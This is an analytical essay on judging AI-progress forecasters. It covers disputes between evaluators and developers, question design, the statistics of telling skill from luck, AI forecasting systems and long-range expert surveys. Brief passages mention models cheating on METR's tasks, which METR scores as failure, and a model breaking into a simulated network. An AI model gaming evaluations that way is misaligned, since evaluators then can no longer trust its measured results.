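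Outside measurements don't always match what a company says about itself. Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the company said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of its report, wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

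The two statements don't strictly conflict, because they are two months apart and METR's range includes values well below two. The range even includes the top of an earlier forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to Zvi, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Someone who forecast in July that Anthropic's AI would double the company's rate of progress by the autumn could be right by METR's central estimate and wrong by Anthropic's latest declaration.

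### Better questions and what they cost

Naming the evaluator in advance prevents arguments about whose score counts. If the AI Digest survey had accepted developers' own scores on FrontierMath, the result might have been quite different, since OpenAI's figure for o3 was about a third higher than Epoch AI's. However, the question then depends on one organisation, which may be slow, lack access to the best model or decide not to test it. Survey organisers could name a second evaluator as a backup, but forecasters would then have to guess which evaluator's score will be used.

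Freezing the version of a benchmark keeps the forecast question the same until it resolves. But it also keeps any errors in the benchmark, and evaluators may stop running the old version once they have a corrected one. Tasks that use live websites can't be frozen. METR could not have measured the time horizons of the newest models with a frozen set of tasks, because its old tasks were too short.

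If a question states a budget, nobody can settle it by spending far more than anyone expected. The question should also specify the number of attempts, the time limit and the harness, since a dollar limit alone would have given a strange answer for Astra. The more of these a question fixes, the less likely anyone is to run exactly that test, so the survey organisers may have to pay for it themselves.

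The Sol case shows why questions also need a rule for disputed results. Organisers could decide in advance to use the figure from METR's standard treatment of cheating, which for Sol is 11.3 hours. This gives a definite answer but risks scoring people against a number that METR itself doesn't trust. Alternatively, organisers could cancel any question where the evaluator calls the result unreliable. That avoids rewarding luck, but it would remove many of the questions about the strongest models, and forecasters have few questions already. Organisers could also ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment of cheating, but this takes respondents more time, and the two answers would hardly count as separate evidence of anyone's skill.

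A clear question can still be hard to forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The institute had designed the test, so confusion about the rules doesn't explain its mistake. A more detailed question would have had to specify whether models keep the public versions' safeguards against hacking, which the tested models lacked. It would also have needed a rule for counting unfinished runs, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished but didn't finish them all.

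### Whether predicting evaluators is the skill people want

Predicting when a company will declare a threshold reached is useful for some purposes. If the company's safety plan takes effect with that declaration, a regulator needs to know when to expect it. Someone who understands how OpenAI writes and revises its risk ratings has useful knowledge, even if they know little about biology.

Evaluation scores can be a poor guide for a regulator who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular dangerous or valuable thing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's November update found a similar weakness when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its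 staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster could have predicted the index and METR's time horizon very well and still been badly wrong about either of these results.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. He bases this on OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. This is a fair criticism, but his own measure depends on which tasks employees choose to give the models. They may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

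Skill at predicting what evaluators will do also complicates comparisons between professions. An AI specialist who knows that OSWorld's tasks keep changing, or that METR counts cheating as failure, could beat a superforecaster without being better at judging what models can do. Like early access to test results, that advantage could be mistaken for lasting skill. Giving every participant the same page of notes on how each evaluator works would remove much of the advantage and take the organisers little effort.

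## How many resolved questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Even when nobody disputes the outcomes, the forecaster with the best average score may just have been lucky. The number of questions needed to tell skill from luck depends on how much the forecasters' probabilities differ and on whether the outcomes of different questions are correlated. For AI milestones, correlated outcomes are the bigger problem.

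### When questions are independent

Suppose Clara always states an event's true probability, p, while David's forecasts are off by d. X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On one question, the gap between David's Brier score and Clara's is

(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X)

David's error of d worsens his Brier score by d² on average. The rest of the difference between his score and Clara's is luck, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)), where p is the true chance. If the true chance is 50%, Clara says 50% and David says 60%, he loses by 0.11 when the event doesn't happen and wins by 0.09 when it does. Clara's average advantage is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so luck is ten times as large as skill on a single question.

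Over n independent questions, Clara's expected lead grows in proportion to n, while luck grows only in proportion to √n. Her expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

n = 1.96² × 4p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5, this gives about 384 questions if David is off by 10 percentage points and about 96 if he is off by 20. With only that many questions, the expected lead is exactly at the threshold, so the observed lead will fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, Clara would need about 784 questions if David is off by 10 points and 196 if he is off by 20.

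The table shows roughly how often Clara would be ahead at all, significantly or not, when every event has a 50% chance.

| Independent questions | David off by 10 points | David off by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 74% |
| 40 | 74% | 90% |
| 100 | 84% | 98% |
| 384 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

So after ten questions, someone who knew every true probability would still trail David almost four times in ten.

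Detecting an error of the same size takes fewer questions when the events are unlikely. If the true chance is 10% and David says 20%, about 138 questions are enough. But people forecasting a 10% event will often be off by less than 10 percentage points. If David says 15%, the number rises to 553.

Only questions on which forecasters disagree can separate them. If Clara and David both say 2%, they get the same score whatever happens. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a related requirement for a good question, that better research and judgement should consistently improve people's results, which rules out asking about the roll of a die. Many of the XPT's 38 resolved questions concerned unlikely events, and most participants presumably gave these low probabilities, so the full set provides less evidence about who is better than 38 questions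 with more disagreement would.

Questions with numerical answers can provide more information about skill. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* describes a test in which people answered 36 questions in two formats. In the first, they assigned probabilities to five ranges of possible answers, and in the second, they gave five values, such as the numbers they thought the answer had a 5% or a 50% chance of falling below. The second format measured skill considerably more consistently and required fewer questions. Questions about AI benchmark scores suit this format well.

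In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay compares two forecasters directly. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For forecasts that typically differ by 0.1 on 100 questions, that limit is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is fairly good evidence of skill. Clara's expected lead over David is only 0.01, so she would lead by more than 0.02 only about one time in six, even though nobody could forecast better than she does.

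MacKay applied the same reasoning to his department's forecasting contest for the 2010 World Cup, which he had won. Over 64 matches, he beat the runner-up, his head of department, by 0.002. The head of department had copied his probabilities from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concluded that he had probably been lucky, and that the contest could rank the leading players only to within three to five places.

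### Why the winner may not be among the best

Luck matters more in a large field, because each additional contestant is another chance for someone to be very lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

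The best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate contestants did worse on average, but their scores varied more, and a few happened to err in the direction of what occurred. In Aldous's example, 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 in total. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects to score 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With ten such rivals, there is about an 80% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster.

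The paradox weakens when nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous raised the smallest typical error to 15 points, the most accurate contestants became the likeliest winners again, though many winners still ranked lower in accuracy. This version is probably closer to AI forecasting, since it is unlikely that anyone in 2021 or 2022 was near the true probabilities. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but admits that people who read the same evidence will tend to err in the same direction.

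He suggests that his results cast some doubt on how the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters, since it promoted people for doing well in a single season. That is a fair worry about any individual superforecaster, but less so about the group, which stayed accurate in later seasons.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, calculate how many independent questions guarantee a good winner when everyone forecasts honestly. With c contestants, an acceptable chance of failure f and an acceptable shortfall ε from the best contestant's average score,

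2 ln(c/f) / ε²

questions are enough. For 400 contestants, a 5% chance of failure and a shortfall of 0.01, that comes to about 180,000 questions. For a shortfall of 0.04, it is about 11,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer questions would usually do. The formula also shows that the size of the field matters much less than the accuracy required, because doubling the number of contestants to 800 adds only 8% to the number of questions.

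### When questions share a cause

All of these figures assume that the outcome of one question has no bearing on another. Suppose instead that the score gaps between two forecasters have a correlation of r for every pair of questions. Then n questions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of questions, and the table gives it for three values of r.

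| Questions asked | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If the correlation between questions is 0.2, 40 questions are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 5. Clara and David's case needs 384 independent questions, which would be impossible to reach if the correlation were above about 0.003.

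The 0.2 is only an illustration, since measuring the correlation for AI questions would take results from many separate years. The correlation is probably well above zero, because a better training method or a jump in computing power can raise scores on mathematics, programming and computer use within months, as reasoning models did after late 2024. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can summarise dozens of benchmarks in one number. The questions in the IARPA contest were probably closer to independent, since a coup in one country usually has little to do with an election in another.

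AI outcomes don't always move together, though. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 were too low on some benchmarks and too high on another, so correctly judging the general pace of progress wasn't enough to do well on all five.

How much the shared cause matters also depends on how the two forecasters differ. The luck in a score gap is 2d(p − X), where d is the difference between their forecasts, so it changes sign with d. If David is too high on every question, a year of fast progress helps him on all of them and a slow year hurts him on all of them, so the luck accumulates. If he is too high on half the questions and too low on the other half, the effects of a fast year largely cancel. Shared causes therefore distort the comparison most when one forecaster consistently gives higher probabilities than the other, which is how AI experts and superforecasters differed in the XPT.

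*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the best forecaster loses. A coin toss decides whether every event in a contest has a 75% chance or every event has a 25% chance. Before the toss, the right forecast for each event is 50%. But over many questions, someone who forecasts 50% will always lose to someone who forecast 75% for everything or to someone who forecast 25%, depending on the toss.

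Suppose heads means a fast year for AI. In a fast year, the bull, who said 75% each time, averages a Brier score of about 0.19, the perfect forecaster 0.25 and the bear 0.44. In a slow year, the bull and the bear swap scores. Over many years, the bull and the bear each average 0.31, which is clearly worse than 0.25, but you can't see this from a single year, even with a thousand questions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves more generally that no contest design can reliably find the best forecaster under every pattern of correlation, because extra questions may add no new information.

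Forecasters can improve their chance of topping a leaderboard by answering many related questions as if one uncertain outcome were sure to happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 who answers questions about American politics in 2025 as if one candidate were certain to win the presidency. This forecaster has a good chance of an excellent score and a good chance of a terrible one, which is better for reaching the top than an honest forecast. On AI questions, a contestant could do the same by treating very fast progress as certain. The scores wouldn't show whether the contestant was gambling or sincerely expected fast progress for good reasons.

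Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each. If the correlation between questions (r) is 0.2 within a year and zero between years, fifty questions in one year are worth 4.6 independent ones, while ten questions in each of five years are worth about 18. The true gain would be smaller, because a fast trend in AI progress can last more than a year, so different years aren't fully independent.

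Recruiting more respondents doesn't solve the problem either. The 421 people who took the AI Digest survey for 2025 all forecast the same few outcomes, so any luck that favored optimists that year favored all of them at once. Epoch AI compared the accuracy of respondents who expected human-level AI early with that of respondents who expected it late. If its test treated respondents as independent, as such tests usually do, it accounted for chance in who answered but not in which year they were forecasting. Even a statistically significant difference would have been weak evidence of skill.

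Resolving hundreds of questions is manageable work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a person with AI assistance typically needed about 6 to 12 minutes to resolve a question, though the hardest took up to 55. At ten minutes each, 384 questions would take 64 hours. Finding 384 AI questions that don't all depend on the same few models would be harder.

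### Four surprises or one

The XPT's four AI outcomes show how much this can change a conclusion. For each outcome, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours the experts' forecasts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
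| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65. Someone who started at even odds on whose probabilities were right should then be more than 98% confident that the experts' were.

Now suppose AI progress could only have been fast or slow, and that fast progress would have produced all four outcomes and slow progress none. The other three results would then add no evidence beyond the first. The evidence would favour the experts by a factor of only 2 to 4, and the undecided person should be about 68% to 79% confident in them.

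The four outcomes are neither fully independent nor a single event. The experts gave one 43.5% and another 8.6%, so they didn't regard them as the same event. If the correlation were 0.5, the four outcomes would be worth 1.6 independent questions, and scaling the evidence down accordingly gives odds of roughly 5 to 1 in the experts' favour. That is reason to lean towards the experts without ignoring the superforecasters.

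Even 5 to 1 may be generous, because the percentages for the three benchmarks probably favour whoever expected the most progress.

### What a short record is worth

A short record is also a poor guide to how someone will do next time. The Spearman–Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gave the expected correlation between seasons of the geopolitical contest, also shows how much reliability falls when a record gets shorter. Reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two equally long sets of questions. Here r is the original reliability and k is the new length divided by the old.

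The calculation starts from the correlation of 0.70 between seasons of the geopolitical contest and assumes that each season's score rested on 100 questions. That number is slightly high, since Karvetski and colleagues had 368 yes-or-no questions over four seasons, or 92 a season, and many people answered only some of them. For a survey of ten questions, k is 10/100, or 0.1, and the reliability falls to about 0.19. If people had typically answered 60 questions a season, the survey's reliability would be 0.28, close to the estimate of about 0.3 from Mellers and colleagues' data.

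With a reliability of 0.19, we should expect someone who scores one standard deviation above average on ten questions to score only about 0.19 standard deviations above average on the next ten. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a fall from the 84th percentile to about the 58th. This drop, called regression to the mean, happens because most of the original lead was luck that is unlikely to recur, so it doesn't mean that the forecaster got worse.

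In 2025, Ajeya Cotra finished third out of 413 on a forecasting leaderboard, which corresponds to about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If nothing else were known about a forecaster with that rank, the best guess for their following year would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average, or the 68th percentile. A reader who had also seen the reasoning behind their forecasts would have more evidence to use.

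People who use track records should therefore shrink them towards the average. Under the assumption of 100 questions a season, the share of an observed lead that should survive works out at

n / (n + 43)

where n is the number of independent questions. This is 19% after ten questions, 50% after 43 and 70% after 100. For correlated questions, n should be the effective number. Forty AI questions with a correlation of 0.2 count as 4.5, so only about a tenth of the lead should survive.

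A short record is weak grounds for following one forecaster instead of averaging several. The best of ten forecasters will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, but after only ten independent questions, shrinkage reduces the expected lead to 0.3. In the XPT, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These figures are rough and come from different contests, but they suggest that averaging is much better after ten questions. After 100 independent questions, the best forecaster's expected lead is about 1.1 standard deviations, so the two approaches are about equally good.

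An organisation with long records can select its most accurate forecasters and then combine their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each geopolitical question and kept those from the twenty or ten people who had been most accurate the previous season. This was one of the two most effective methods they tried; the other used the quality of people's written explanations. Selection helped more when they combined the forecasts by taking the mean than when they took the median, which already limits the influence of outlying forecasts. Someone combining AI forecasts today has much shorter records, and should give everyone nearly equal weight.

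A separate test of ability could partly replace a track record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across a wide variety of questions. That implies a correlation of 0.87 between test scores and accuracy, higher than the 0.70 between whole seasons of the geopolitical contest. This gap is a reason for caution, because the test's figure probably depends on how the researchers measured accuracy. Even so, a one-hour test would be useful in a field where ten good questions take a year to resolve. Its developers could check whether it predicts accuracy on AI milestones by giving it to people who enter AI surveys.

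### AI forecasters as a fixed comparison

An AI model could make forecasters' scores from different years easier to compare, because it can answer any number of questions and its developers can keep an old version unchanged. If the same version answered every year's survey with the same instructions and the same access to news, human forecasters could compare their scores with its score. Beating it by a similar margin in several years would be better evidence of lasting skill than ranking high each year among a changing group of rivals.

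ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced, shows how hard it is to set up a comparison between forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

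"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". Clara and David would also be statistically indistinguishable if they answered few enough questions. In the institute's tests of whether AI and superforecasters were equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest superforecaster lead.

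The more serious dispute is about the human forecasts. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024. To compare them with AI forecasts on later questions, it uses a statistical extrapolation that it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects that the 2024 forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments on teamwork support this objection. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment argues that if they work under the same conditions as in 2024, the new round will provide more recent forecasts but leave this problem unsolved.

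AI systems may be copying prediction-market prices. When GPT-4.5 could see those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. If a model repeats the market's price, its score reflects how well the market did, and markets change from year to year as traders come and go.

Other comparisons that use recent human forecasts have favoured people. In the contests listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat AI systems in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, by 8.9 to 20 points on Metaculus's scale. In the last quarter of 2024, the 95% range for their lead just included zero, so anyone who saw only that quarter might have concluded that AI had caught up.

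None of these results is mainly about AI milestones. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and only 259 concerned science and technology. A model that matches superforecasters on conflict statistics might be much better or worse than they are at predicting benchmark scores. It would also have some general expectation about the pace of AI progress, so a year of fast progress would help or hurt it on every AI question at once, as it would a human forecaster with a similar expectation.

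## Whether short-range accuracy says anything about distant milestones

Forecasters who were the most accurate about last year's benchmarks are a good guide to when general AI will arrive only if their accuracy came from skill and the same skill works for distant milestones. After ten questions, most of a forecaster's lead is probably luck. Predicting next year's score on SWE-bench Verified mostly means extending a trend and knowing which models are coming. Predicting when AI will be able to do every job means judging whether the trend will last for decades and whether high scores will lead to broad usefulness.

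Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has publicly argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is what they expect to follow from rapid progress on benchmarks. If both forecast a score of 80% and the result is 81%, both did well, and the result is no reason to prefer either AGI date. The AI Digest survey for 2025 is consistent with this, since respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

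### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The XPT's organisers wanted to know whether forecasters' short-range accuracy was related to their beliefs about the long run. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

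This makes a strong relationship unlikely. Neither the people most worried about AI nor those least worried can claim that the best short-range forecasters in the XPT agreed with them.

A weaker relationship could still exist, hidden by luck in the short-range scores. Suppose real forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with people's long-run estimates. The observed correlation would be 0.3 times the square root of the scores' reliability. If reliability grows with the number of questions as it did in the geopolitical contest, the observed correlation would be about 0.21 with 38 independent questions, or about 0.13 if the 38 carried only as much information as ten independent ones. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could easily have missed a relationship of this size. Many of the questions also had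 nothing to do with AI.

The result doesn't show whether accurate short-range forecasters are better at long-range judgement. Nobody knows the right answers for 2100, so the institute could only check whether these forecasters gave different answers from the rest, and they didn't. Their answers may have been less scattered around the same average, but the median of the best short-range forecasters was much the same as the whole group's.

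### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Very few long-range forecasts that gave probabilities have reached their deadlines. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

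Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock counted people as specialists if they said the topic was a substantial part of their professional work, which gave him 15 nuclear specialists over the two years and nine border specialists. The table shows average Brier scores. The base-rate rule gives every country the frequency with which the event actually happened. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

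| Topic and distance | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no difference to forecasts about borders. In forecasts 25 years ahead, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to cases where it didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%, so the specialists were more accurate on both. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the science behind building a bomb is much better defined than the science of why borders move.

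Everyone's errors grew as they forecast further ahead, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear status. Some of that growth is unavoidable because more happens in 25 years than in five, and the base-rate rule accounts for this. On these rounded scores, the nuclear specialists' error was about a third of the rule's at ten years and half of it at 25. The border forecasters' error was about two thirds of the rule's at ten years and about seven eighths of it at 25. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at the longest range.

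So some foresight can last 25 years, at least on a slow-moving subject. The study is weaker evidence that people who forecast well at short range also forecast well at long range. It compares specialists with non-specialists, but doesn't check whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25. Accuracy at the three distances also depends partly on the same events. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who had given this a high probability in 1997 got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years for the same judgement. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status. The main significance test treats 126 combinations of country, year and distance as independent, which probably makes the specialists' lead look more certain than it is.

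Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI has changed much faster than national borders since 2021.

The 1997 group also forecast the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists put it at 5% within ten years and the non-specialists at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same answer for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so relying on the specialists for their better record hardly changes the forecast for 2097.

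The two groups gave nearly the same forecast for a hundred years, but their reasoning differed. A steady risk of 5% per decade adds up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40% over a century, which is what the specialists said. A steady 13% per decade adds up to 75%, far above the non-specialists' 42%. The risk needn't be steady, and a group average isn't one person's forecast, but the specialists' answers were more consistent with each other. Researchers can check this kind of consistency without waiting until 2097.

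The specialists' lead also depended on no war breaking out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have averaged a Brier score of 0.85 on these forecasts, worse than the non-specialists' 0.73. Similarly, AI forecasters who gain a good reputation by giving low probabilities to sudden jumps depend on those jumps not happening.

### How the expected date of human-level AI has moved

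Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions and like older predictions that had already failed.

The best modern series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the questions the same so that people could compare the answers. The latest survey took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the survey's main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the years by which respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every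 task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the shift in the first date between 2022 and 2023 at 13 years, presumably because of rounding.)

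The latest forecast for when AI could do every task was 18 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common. But in 2016 the forecast was 45 years away. The predicted date has therefore moved earlier, whereas it would have moved later if researchers always thought human-level AI was about twenty years off.

A large change in a forecast date can be reasonable. Without surprises, the date should move slightly later each year, because each year without human-level AI rules out the earliest possibilities. Moving it earlier therefore requires evidence that progress is faster than expected. There was plenty between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which surprised many people who worked in AI.

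Still, forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to guess which way they will revise next. Someone who expects to say 2042 next year should say 2042 now. All three revisions in the "every task" column moved the date earlier, which could mean that researchers kept reacting too slowly. This is weak evidence, since three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if earlier and later were equally likely each time.

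The answers about occupations are harder to defend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for automating all occupations moved 26 years later, while the date for all tasks moved two years earlier. It is hard to think of news that should have had both effects. In the next survey, the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The method is probably part of the problem. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance of each outcome within 10, 25 and 50 years, then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. For anyone who gave less than 50% at 50 years, the 50% date was an extrapolation that depended on the curve's shape. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a later reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that others can use to test such choices.

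The 2016 answers also contradicted each other in a way that no curve explains. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task within 30 years, but put the automation of AI research 109 years away. AI research is one of the tasks, so the second date can't sensibly be later than the first. North American respondents expected machines to do every task in 74 years rather than 30. Seniority and citations had no clear relationship with the dates people gave.

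In the latest survey, the difference in wording changed the answer by 56 years, about three times as much as the answer about tasks has shifted since 2016. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large. The direction of change is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because the wording stayed nearly the same from survey to survey. But even the direction may partly reflect who answered. The 2016 survey drew on two conferences, while the latest drew on six conferences and journals and had a response rate of 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

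### What came of the 2016 forecasts

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, and that didn't happen. A 10% forecast was compatible with either outcome, so we can't tell much about their judgement from this.

The milestones are more informative. Grace and colleagues highlighted forecasts of 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for truck driving and 2031 for retail work. Language models were writing competent school essays by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast. The translation forecast looks about right, since by 2024 they translated widely spoken languages well, though they did worse on languages with little written material.

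The researchers thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached by these dates, so one early arrival doesn't show that their forecasts were wrong. A fair test would use all the milestones. The researchers gave 20 of the 32 at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2026, so if they were well calibrated, AI should have reached at least ten or so of those 20 by now. The essays and translation aren't representative of the rest, because both are language tasks, where AI has advanced unusually fast. Milestones that need a robot may have turned out very differently.

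### The same people, nine months later

The AI Impacts surveys have different respondents each time, so they can't show whether individuals change their minds sensibly. LEAP can, because some of its respondents have answered the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is one of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is one of the millennium (such as agriculture).

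The average rose by 0.20 among experts, to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, to 7.89. Small increases like these are a reasonable response to nine months of fast progress. The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, but one point is the difference between electricity and agriculture. Of all participants, 15% moved up by more than one point and 11% moved down by more than one point.

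If news about AI had caused most of the big changes, they should mostly have gone in the same direction. Some members may have interpreted the news differently, but the changes in the two directions nearly balanced, which suggests that many members simply answered differently on another day. The average stayed steady partly because these changes cancelled out, so it is a better guide to distant questions than any one member's answer.

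### Substitutes for waiting

Researchers have proposed several ways to reward or check long-range forecasts before the outcomes are known. One is to have two panels of careful forecasters answer the same distant question, and to pay each person according to how close they come to the other panel's median. If everyone expects the other panel to try to answer correctly, their best strategy is to do the same.

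Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another panel penalises anyone who knows something that panel doesn't. In the XPT, the experts gave 8.6% to AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. If the organisers had scored superforecasters on the squared distance from that figure, one who privately believed the chance was 50% would have lost 0.17 points by saying so and none by repeating 8.6%. AI then reached gold-level performance, so the better forecast would have received the worse score.

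People can also mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events. LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the experts' average was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP's AGI forecast also depends partly on how panelists will use the term "AGI". Experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do.

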